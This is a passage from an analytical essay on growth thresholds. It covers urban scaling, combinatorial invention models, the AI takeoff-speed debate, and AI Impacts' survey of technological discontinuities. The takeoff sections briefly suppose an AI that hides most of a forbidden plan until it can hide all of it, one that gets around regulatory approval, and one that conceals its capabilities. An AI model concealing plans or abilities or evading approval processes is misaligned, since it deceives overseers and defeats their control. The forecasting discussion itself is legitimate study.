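where N is a city's population, Y is a quantity such as total wages, and Y₀ is the same for every city at a given date. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* divides the results into three classes. Quantities that depend on social contact, such as income and patents, have an exponent above 1. Individual needs such as housing have an exponent of about 1, and infrastructure has one below 1. The 2007 figures were 1.27 for new patents, 1.12 for total wages and 0.83 for road surface. A city with twice the population therefore has about 21% more patents per person, 9% higher wages per person and 11% less road per person.

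Each doubling of a city's population raises output per person by the same percentage at every size. *Universities Scale Like Cities* gives a typical exponent of 1.15 for economic output and innovation in cities of 100,000 to 10 million people, and attributes the advantage of larger cities to specialisation and more contacts. It puts the gain from each doubling at about 15%, but an exponent of 1.15 gives 11% per person. Output per person doubles over the whole range, and there is no threshold population at which a city becomes productive.

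Bettencourt's team also used the law to predict how a single city grows. In simplified form, their equation is

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

The first term is the growth that the city's output could support, and the second is the part that upkeep uses up. If β is below 1, upkeep catches up with output and the population stops growing at a ceiling. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* compares this case to animals, whose metabolism grows more slowly than their size. If β is above 1, output per person keeps rising while upkeep per person stays the same, so a city that starts with a surplus reaches an infinite population at a finite date. Suppose β is 1.15, output could initially support growth of 6% a year, and upkeep uses up 4 percentage points of that. The city starts out growing by 2% a year and reaches its singularity after 183 years.

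Resources would run out before a city reached its singularity, so Bettencourt's team argued that the city must avoid the crisis through a major innovation that restarts growth with new constants. Larger cities have less time to find one. If upkeep is negligible, a city ten times as large with the same constants has 29% less time before its singularity, so innovations have to come at ever shorter intervals as a city grows.

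This growth law has a critical size only if it includes upkeep, which adds a tipping point below which the city shrinks. Even without upkeep, the law's constants must be reset repeatedly for its predictions to remain possible. The law doesn't predict when these resets will happen or which constants they will change. An innovation that only made everyone more productive would raise the constant a and bring the singularity closer. Almost any growth record can be fitted by a series of curves if each can have its own constants, so evidence for resets must come from outside the population figures.

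Comparing cities is also a doubtful way to predict their growth. Large cities may be richer than small ones in a given year even if no city followed that pattern as it grew. New York City's population rose only from 7.9 million in 1950 to 8.8 million in 2020, although its suburbs grew faster.

Even the exponents depend on how researchers draw city boundaries and fit the curve. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using different cut-offs for population density and commuting. Most quantities rose roughly in proportion to population, and where they didn't, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. An exponent of 1 would remove the singularity and leave exponential growth.

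The statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed American output and income in 2011 and couldn't distinguish a power law from other curves, including logarithmic growth in output per person. He also found that a city's size predicts relatively little of the difference in income per person. A power law and a logarithmic curve that both give a city of 10 million twice the output per person of a city of 100,000 differ by at most about 6% in between. But if output per person rises logarithmically, total output, and with it the city's growth, follows roughly N log N, Ord's example of super-exponential growth without a singularity. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends on which curve is used, and the data don't show which is right.

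Some of the scatter around the curve may have local causes. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, argue that per-person figures mix the general effect of size with the circumstances of each city. With an exponent of 1.15, a city of a million should produce 41% more per person than one of 100,000. If it produces only 30% more, it is doing worse than expected for its size, even though it would still rank above the smaller city in output per person.

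### Combining inventions

City size stands in for the number of possible contacts between people. The theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP, counts possible combinations of things. The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that lies one step away from what already exists, and he and several co-authors, including Roger Koppl and Mike Steel, applied the idea to technology. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) gives the equation as

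M_(t+1) = M_t + Σ α^i C(M_t, i)

M_t is the number of items at step t, and C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The sum runs from single items, which people can modify, up to the combination of all M_t items. The constant α lies between 0 and 1, so larger combinations get less weight. *Biocosmology* (2022) justifies this by presuming that larger combinations are harder to find and test.

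Suppose there are 10 items and α is 0.1. Single items lead to 10 × 0.1 = 1 new item. The 45 pairs add 45 × 0.01 = 0.45, and the 120 triples add 0.12. Larger combinations add about 0.02, so the total rises to 11.6. (The fractions are averages.) The next steps give 13.6, 16.3, 20.0, 25.7, 36.3, 67.1, 666 and then a number with 28 digits.

The sum always equals (1 + α)^M − 1, which makes longer runs easy to calculate. In the table, α = 0.01 and new items arrive continuously. The last column gives the growth exponent of the power law that would match growth at each size.

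| Items | Steps from the start | Growth rate per step | Matching growth exponent (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.05% | 1.05 |
| 20 | 65 | 1.10% | 1.10 |
| 50 | 143 | 1.29% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 190 | 1.70% | 1.58 |
| 200 | 222 | 3.16% | 2.31 |
| 500 | 236 | 28.8% | 5.01 |

The first tenfold increase takes 190 steps, and M reaches infinity 46 steps later. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) describes this general pattern as an extended plateau followed by a sharp explosive divergence. The rule and the value of α stay the same throughout. At first, nearly all new items come from modifying single ones, so growth is almost exponential at 1% a step, which looks flat on ordinary axes. But the number of larger combinations rises much faster than the number of items, and eventually most new items come from those combinations.

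The rise is therefore a crossover, like the earlier one between single inventions and pairs. When α is 0.01, combinations overtake single items at about 127 items. The bend also appears on a logarithmic plot, unlike the knee of an exponential, and α determines the size at which it occurs. As in Roodman's simulated economy, the sudden rise can happen without a special cause, such as a new institution or a change in the human mind.

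Forgetting can turn this crossover into a tipping point, as it did for pairs of inventions. If people lose 2% of their items at each step, the tipping point is at the same 127 items. If they lose less than 1%, there is no tipping point and even a small stock grows. Cortês and colleagues study the balance between innovation and extinction, along with a variant in which exponential growth replaces the plateau. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) adds geography, so that innovation spreads in waves that can keep producing new items or end in extinction. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022) adds goods that help to produce other goods. A set of goods that sustained one another this way would be closer to a feedback threshold than anything in the basic equation.

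### What would fix the constants

The evidence for TAP is mostly that its curve resembles the curves of real cases. *Is There a 4th Law* claims a rough fit to the growing complexity of molecules, living species and human tools, and takes the range of cases as a sign that the equation captures something fundamental. But many equations produce a long slow period followed by a steep rise, including any hyperbola and Roodman's model with decay. *Biocosmology* itself calls the equation simplistic and deterministic.

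The date of the explosion is also very sensitive to constants that nobody has measured independently. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.011 moves it from step 237 to step 207, and lowering α to 0.001 delays it until about step 4,600. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) analyses a version in which the time until the explosion is proportional to 2^(−M₀), where M₀ is the starting number of items, so counting one more item at the start halves the wait. Yet there is no rule for deciding whether a bicycle is one item or several dozen, or how many years a step lasts. Anyone free to choose α, M₀ and the length of a step can place the explosion at the industrial revolution, so a match with that date is not evidence for the model. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theory to language models, where it is even less clear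 what to count as one item.

A better test would use records of the components of inventions. In the TAP equation, the average number of existing items that go into a new one is almost exactly the p in the last column of the table. It should be between one and two when there are 100 items, about five when there are 500, and ten when there are 1,000. If inventors seldom combine more than three things at a time, however many are available, p would never rise much above 3. Growth would still be hyperbolic, but it would turn upwards less abruptly. The records could show whether the number of components keeps rising or levels off, and would give an estimate of α that doesn't come from the curve it is supposed to explain.

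## Whether human-level intelligence is a threshold

Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with sticks, but no group of chimpanzees has accumulated technology as humans have. Their ancestors separated from ours only about seven million years ago. Some writers conclude that the human line crossed a threshold in intelligence and that machines may cross one too. Others think natural selection is a poor guide to engineering.

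### Chimpanzees and the Moon

*If Anyone Builds It* gives an anatomical case for a threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra organ for engineering. Only humans have reached the Moon, yet the main difference between the two brains is that the human one is three or four times as large.

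The essayist Scott Alexander adds neuron counts to the comparison in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first step produced a cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

In a September 2021 written exchange with Christiano about how suddenly AI would become powerful, Yudkowsky attributes the difference to generality. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal evolved under pressure to be good at them. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and the resulting brain could also do nuclear engineering. Since selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, Yudkowsky infers that a small addition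 to a chimpanzee-like design can give a brain ability in many fields at once. AI developers might come across a similar addition.

A threshold for human-level intelligence can't depend on brain size alone. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Language models have also grown by much more than brains did between chimpanzees and humans. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, four years later. That thousandfold increase is equivalent to the proportional increase from chimpanzee to human brains, compounded five or six times.

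Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what the variable is. They suggest that human ancestors might have crossed the threshold through communication, the abstract concepts that made communication worthwhile, or something nobody has thought of. AI might need only another three- or fourfold increase in size, or it might need a new architecture and a decade of research. Human evolution may therefore show that a threshold existed, but it doesn't provide a value to look for in a machine.

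### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered the argument from evolution in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but those changes would have spread only if they also led to more offspring. Selection for culture was especially weak because selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on what they know. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they could improve quickly. Christiano expects gradual progress only in whatever a process selects for. Evolution selected for fitness, but AI developers select for usefulness throughout.

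Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. The jump comes from correcting an oversight that a company interested in profit would not normally make.

In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky granted that progress would look somewhat different if designers were aiming at generality. But he objected that Christiano had only given a reason why the two histories might differ, then assumed smooth progress as the default without deriving a curve for AI. Whatever selection was rewarding, it still produced a design that gained many abilities from a small change. This shows that such designs exist, but not that developers would reach one before building less general systems of great economic value, which is what the two men disagree about.

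Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but far from convincing. He asked why other animals lack culture anywhere near as advanced as ours, and gave rough probabilities to three main explanations:

| Explanation | Probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced culture isn't useful until other mental and social skills are good enough | 40% | Abilities might rise abruptly |
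| Culture would have been useful, but selection didn't favour it directly | 45% | Christiano's reply holds for evolution |
| Culture is too complex to evolve until other skills are in place | 15% | Abilities might rise abruptly once the other skills exist |

Ngo also doubted that developers would avoid oversights like evolution's, giving only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Such a delay could make the eventual jump larger if new ideas multiply the value of computing power, because computing gets cheaper while the idea is overlooked. Developers may also be unable to select for usefulness directly. They trained GPT-3 to predict text, and its wider abilities were a by-product, much as engineering ability was a by-product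 of human evolution. Christiano accepts that this happens within a single training run, but not across the whole field, where people keep the systems that turn out to be useful.

Readers of Ngo's post disagreed about what his numbers implied. He had given a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. One commenter reasoned that Christiano needed both this claim and the one about developers to be true, which left only a 15% chance that he was right. Another replied that such changes must exist, since humans evolved, and that the real question was what each process selects for. By analogy, a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late may learn it very fast because of earlier training in mathematics. A graph of their skill in algebra would then show a jump that is absent from a graph of their skill in physics.

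The comments also describe a hypothetical test that would separate the two views. Breeders would select monkeys over many generations for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would improve much more gradually than human ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the one in human ancestors.

### Brains or accumulated culture

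On a rival account, human technology owes much more to inherited knowledge than to the individual brain. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, describes how humans left Africa about 60,000 years ago and by 10,000 years ago lived in every habitat on land except Antarctica and some remote islands. They could survive in deserts and on tundra because they had suitable clothing, weapons, containers and boats. Their brains had been about as large as ours for many thousands of years before anyone farmed, so most of the technological progress from chimpanzees' tools to Moon rockets happened without any further growth of the brain.

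Culture could still have had a threshold in how accurately people copied one another, a subject on which Ngo cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each holder of a skill has one pupil, who learns it successfully 90% of the time, an average of ten people, including the inventor, hold the skill before it disappears. At 95%, the average is twenty. This number rises more and more steeply as copying improves, but the skill always disappears eventually unless copying is perfect. If each holder has two pupils, however, there is a true feedback threshold at 50%, because above that each holder produces more than one successor on average. A commenter on Ngo's post noted that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. Different skills would cross their thresholds at different times, so total knowledge might grow smoothly, as it did with the hundred skills in the earlier model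 of population size.

If copying made the difference, AI is already past that threshold. Software can be copied without errors, and language models learn from a large part of human writing before anyone uses them. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. Quintin Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because genes don't record it. Culture let humans pass on what they learned, and the sudden accumulation of knowledge looks like a leap in intelligence. According to Pope, AI training has no comparable loss whose removal would produce a similar leap.

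This weakens the argument from evolution considerably, but it doesn't explain why the species that accumulated culture is also the one whose individual members can reason about almost anything, or why a few inventors and scientists have contributed far more than others with the same cultural inheritance. General reasoning may have made copying more accurate, since someone who understands why a tool works is less likely to leave out an essential part. In that case, it would be hard to tell a threshold in individual reasoning from a threshold in culture.

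### The engine and its last part

Much of the 2021 exchange was about whether a nearly complete AI would be nearly as powerful as a complete one. Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would come after AI that was "merely very powerful", and that AI great at improving itself would come after AI mediocre at it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably true but uninformative, because the weaker system might come only days or hours earlier. He gave the examples of the Chicago pile, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes did not fly at 20% of the speed of their first successful aeroplane.

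The earlier example of an engine without its pistons comes from a reader's account of Yudkowsky's view. In that account, adding the missing part takes the locomotive from perhaps one kilometre an hour to a hundred, with no period at an intermediate speed. Another reader replied that the history of steam supports Christiano's view. Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 was weak and wasteful, Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was better, and James Watt made engines far more efficient later in the century.

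The power per tonne of steam engines rose gradually, but there was still a threshold, because an engine could haul itself only once that ratio was high enough. Pumping paid for improvements while engines were still too heavy to move themselves. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether AI that can't yet do research on its own has a use that similarly pays for improvements.

Alexander thinks there is a middle ground between AI that gives researchers no help and AI that replaces them. In 2022 he pointed to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which probably helped researchers a little, and to laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. If AI can take over research in the same way, people will do less and less of the work until they do none. Yudkowsky's view requires that better AI bring almost no extra help until it suddenly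 brings a great deal. Alexander thinks anyone who predicts such a jump needs specific evidence for it. But he reports that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap to overwhelmingly powerful AI, at about one in three.

Yudkowsky's other examples concern what an AI does, which can change abruptly even if its abilities don't. An AI that could hide 95% of a forbidden plan would have a reason to wait until it could hide all of it before acting. Regulation can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky observes that designing a vaccine already takes only about a day and that approval takes most of the remaining time, so faster design would barely affect the economy unless an AI could also get around the approval process.

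Christiano replied that he was willing to predict gradual change in any measure of impact Yudkowsky chose, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. His own test uses the time the world economy takes to double. They had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on, because both expected trends to continue for a while. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. In early estimates, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast but is only weak evidence for his theory, because he had based the estimate on a sense that theorem-proving programs had received too little attention.

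### Equal speed at the crossover

Christiano also argues, without relying on historical comparisons, that when AI overtakes people as the main source of AI progress, it must be improving AI about as fast as they are. If it were much faster, it would have overtaken them earlier. He expected human researchers alone to double AI's efficiency about once a year, so with AI contributing equally, the doubling time at the crossover would be about six months. After that he expected roughly hyperbolic growth.

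A small extension of the earlier crossover models shows how much this argument proves. Let A be the quality of AI and A* its value at the crossover, and suppose that people alone would double A every year. Then

growth rate = 0.693 × [1 + (A/A*)^n]

The 1 stands for the human contribution and (A/A*)^n for AI's. The power n measures how steeply AI's contribution to research rises with its quality. When A equals A*, the two are equal and A is growing at a rate that would double it in six months, whatever the value of n. But the time during which the two remain comparable depends heavily on n:

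| n | Effect of doubling A on AI's contribution | Time for AI's contribution to go from a tenth of the human one to ten times it | Time from the crossover to the model's singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 times | 13 months | 4 months |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| 30 | About a billion times | 6 weeks | 12 days |

Christiano is right that the speeds must match at some moment if AI's contribution rises continuously, but the match may last for years or only a few weeks. A high n resembles the locomotive that needs one more part, except that the change is smooth. So the argument rules out a jump at the crossover but not a very fast change around it. To show that the change would be slow, Christiano also needs evidence that partial improvements in AI bring partial gains in research.

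His argument also assumes that people use AI for research as soon as it can help. Several frictions could make this false. Researchers might overlook a method for years, as Ngo feared. A company might keep an AI away from its own research until it trusted the system, then give it full access. An AI might hide what it could do. Or a promising result might persuade a company to suddenly spend ten times as much on computing. If n is 1 and that raised A tenfold, AI's contribution could jump from half the human contribution to five times it, with no period near equality. Christiano thought frictions like these were a more plausible cause of a fast takeoff than a hidden gap in what intelligence can do. He also expected them to shrink as more money went into AI, because investors would pay people to look for overlooked methods. He attributed the surprising success of AlphaGo, the program that beat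 a champion at the board game Go in 2016, to how little anyone had previously spent on the problem.

Christiano believes that culture overtook biological evolution in the same way, when both were changing at similar speeds. The record is only loosely consistent with this. In Hanson's fit to world product, foragers' output doubled every 224,000 years, while human ancestors' brains doubled in size twice in about seven million years. By that measure culture was already about fifteen times as fast, but a doubling of brain size may not equal a doubling of ability, and Hanson's earliest data are doubtful. The comparison at least suggests that culture was changing slowly when it overtook biological evolution and became fast much later.

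### How long machines take to pass people

For most tasks, human performance plays no special role in how machines improve. A chess program, for example, improves by the same methods whether its opponent is a beginner or a champion. Machines could still cross the range of human ability very quickly, but in chess they spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used chess as more direct evidence than an argument from brain similarity. According to that argument, the brains of average and brilliant people are almost identical, so a machine that matched an average person might be expected to match Einstein soon afterwards. Grace found that this argument doesn't work in a straightforward way.

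AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, later collected crossing times for several tasks:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional or superhuman | About 20 years |
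| ImageNet, a test of recognising pictures | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The human range in chess is very wide. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it at 800 to 2,882 on the Elo scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as many points in games between them, so a player at the top of the range would be expected to outscore one at the bottom by more than 100,000 to one. By 2020, chess programs had continued to improve for 11 years after becoming superhuman. Go programs had done so for 3 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

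The figures are less exact than they look in the table. Korzekwa (2020) lists the StarCraft program as superhuman, while the project's index rates it as high professional. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks, developers test programs only against experts, so nobody knows when the programs passed beginner level. The three years for ImageNet cover a much narrower range of human ability than the other figures, which start with beginners.

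Mathematical contests suggest that AI can now cross the human range much faster than it did in older games. In 2021 Christiano's median guess was that programs would solve about 10% of a restricted set of Olympiad problems five years later. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on a problem. A year later its new system scored 35 within the contest's time limits, as did OpenAI's. A few pupils still got full marks, so the systems had not passed the top of the human range, but they had covered most of it in a few years. One contest can't establish a trend, and developers were spending far more on AI in 2025 than anyone had ever spent on draughts, but the long crossings in older games are weak evidence that the next ones will be slow.

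### Replacing a worker outright

Being better than people at one task is different from being able to do a whole job. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander imagines AI doing 1% of the work of creating new AI, then 2%, 5% and 50%, and eventually all of it. If AI does its share in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work goes 1.01 times as fast when AI does 1% of it, twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. At 100%, people no longer limit the pace, though computing power or the time experiments take may still limit it.

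The last percentage point therefore makes an enormous difference, but if AI's share of the tasks rises gradually, research is already very fast before people become unnecessary. The change would be sudden only if AI's share jumped, say from 50% to 100%, because the remaining tasks all depended on the same missing ability. Ngo gives a reason to expect a gradual rise. A wild animal with a serious gap in its skills usually dies, but people can fill the gaps in an AI's skills, so the AI can be valuable long before it can do everything.

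Replacing workers outright would also change how the workforce grows. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, while copying a program takes very little time, and Alexander notes that running millions of copies would cost much less than training millions of employees. Kremer's loop between people and ideas weakened when richer families stopped having more children. Machine workers could restore it, because their owners could spend the extra output on more machines, which would produce more ideas. Human performance would then be more than an external benchmark, because passing it would start a feedback loop. The loop would also depend on cost. If an AI could do everything a researcher does but cost ten times the researcher's salary to run, few employers would use it, and the loop would not start until the price fell.

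## Jumps and bends in measured technological progress

Chess programs improved through the whole human range without a visible jump, but other technologies have progressed less regularly. A measured trend can jump, as when one new machine delivers decades of progress at once, or bend, so that progress continues at a different rate. Either might mean that a process has crossed a threshold. How often jumps and bends appear depends a good deal on what people measure and how they extend the earlier trend.

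### A survey of jumps

The largest search for jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors, and measures each jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the measure subtracts the time that actually passed, a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a jump.

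The number of years depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If the record in this example had been growing exponentially, by a third of a percent a year, the new machine would be about 81 years early instead of 95. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else. After a jump, they kept using the old trend and recognised a new, faster one only after two jumps in a row. They called a jump large if it equalled at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

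The study found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress across 38 trends, and 39 of the jumps were large. Most of the large ones occurred in trends too sparse or noisy to predict the next point with confidence. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and these came from ten events and affected 12 trends.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
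| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
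| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

A share of 12 in 38 overstates how often technologies jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching online for pictures of abrupt graphs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large robust jumps were rare, at about one per thousand years in a trend on average, but that they supplied an average of 14% of all the progress in a trend.

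Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin didn't abruptly reduce deaths from syphilis in the United States, which were already falling. AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to the method. It was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had existed for just two years. Particle accelerators and transatlantic cables also improved smoothly.

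### Why trends jump

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that didn't count until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But a nonstop crossing requires a range of about 1,600 miles, and by the time aircraft had that range, in 1919, they were roughly four times as fast as the best liner. The width of the ocean, a threshold external to the technology, turned sixteen years of gradual improvement into a single jump in crossing speed.

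Missiles show the same effect in a stricter form. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it sets off at about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft to have made the crossing by 1945 averaged 288 knots, so the first missile to cross had to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and the required speed could be calculated from simple physics.

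*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests two causes of jumps in progress. One is neglect. Few people were working on powered flight, so a small team could make several of the necessary breakthroughs within a few years. The other is that some technologies don't work at all until every part is in place. Guns had neither feature. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several respects, and many separate inventions improved them over centuries. The essay concludes that smooth progress is the reasonable default, but that someone who predicts a jump doesn't face an enormous burden of proof.

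A third cause of jumps has little to do with technology. Anyone with enough money can break a record for size if they are willing to sacrifice other qualities. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a ship would be a good idea. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss, and nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. The Paris Gun's designers gave up accuracy and payload to reach a record altitude. The pyramids that followed Djoser's held the height record for nearly four thousand years. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

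None of these three projects made the next improvement easier, so they are poor evidence for a threshold in growth itself. A lasting change in the rate of progress is better evidence. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the pattern may come from how jumps are measured. If records come 20 years apart and progress becomes ten times as fast, the next record will contain 200 years of progress at the old rate. It will register as a jump of 180 years even if progress was steady at the new rate.

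The Royal Navy's largest warships are the most instructive case for self-similar growth. Between 1637 and 1876, their tonnage made eleven jumps equal to more than ten years of progress on the earlier trend, if that trend is extended as a line or an exponential. If it is extended as a hyperbola, there are no such jumps. A hyperbola also reduces the Great Eastern's jump in ship size from 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13. The warship hyperbola reaches infinite tonnage in the late 1860s, but like von Foerster's curve for population, it stopped fitting the data before reaching infinity. The apparent series of thresholds may have been a single accelerating curve, followed by a limit that the curve did not include.

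### Nuclear explosives by weight and by cost

In 1940, no explosive was twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945, according to Grace, the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960, five million times. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to nearly twice its strength. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump to nuclear weapons equaled around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than three thousand years under other ways of modeling the earlier trend.

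Per dollar, the first nuclear weapons were no clear improvement at all.

| Explosive | Approximate cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,500 |
| One more nuclear bomb, 1946 | 16,800 |
| First nine nuclear bombs, including development | 111,000 |
| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | 400 |

These figures are rough. The prices for chemical explosives leave out casings and fuses, so complete conventional bombs may have cost as much as an additional nuclear one. The planned weapons of 2013 were partly refurbished old ones. But nothing in the data suggests that energy per dollar jumped in 1945. It seems to have improved about fortyfold over the next seven decades.

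Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, argues that energy per dollar may be the better measure of progress if the aim was to explode things cheaply. She guesses that progress is smoother on measures closer to what people care about, because people search hard for improvements and usually find many small ones. She also considers a simpler explanation, that people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so no project suddenly becomes a bargain. This doesn't fit the history of the bomb, because a few years earlier even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall.

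A critic in the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people who want to see smooth progress choose the measure and period that show it. The critic argues that the atomic bomb mattered because physics allows such a concentration of energy. On this view, trends in the strength or price of older explosives could not have revealed that, and measurements of atomic masses would have been a better guide.

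The critic is right about the effect on war. A B-29, which carried the first nuclear weapons, could lift about nine tonnes, so delivering 20,000 tonnes of TNT would have taken more than 2,000 flights. Grace herself notes that the cost of planes and crews may have changed more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. Energy per dollar would be a better measure for a mining company, which can bring explosives by rail. But anyone whose plans depended on weight still faced a jump, even if a measure chosen afterwards shows smoother progress.

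The cause of the jump in energy per kilogram is clearer than how best to measure the jump. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) compares the energy in chemical and nuclear fuels. The richest chemical fuel on her list, hydrogen, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the poorest nuclear one, tritium, holds about 580,000. That gap alone doesn't rule out a weak first nuclear weapon. The first turbojet cars to beat piston-engine cars, for example, were only a little faster, although jets could in principle go much faster. Grace suggests that the need for a critical mass prevented a similarly small first step in nuclear weapons, though a month earlier she had written that critical mass played only a small part in the jump.

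A reader of that essay replied that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Poor-quality plutonium produces a small explosion because the bomb blows itself apart too soon, and the American Davy Crockett weapon had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT. Even the Davy Crockett released hundreds of times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so the gap in energy per kilogram remains. The preparations were also more gradual than a count of finished bombs suggests, since that count shows no progress until the first test. About 90% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, went on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium.

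### Exponential and faster trends

Bends are harder to establish than jumps because they require enough data to measure two slopes. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) looked for bends in six series: the data stored in a given volume, the capacity of communication lines, the speed of calculation, and each of these per dollar. Five of the series go back to the punched cards and mechanical calculators of the nineteenth century. Each series includes only the points that set a record.

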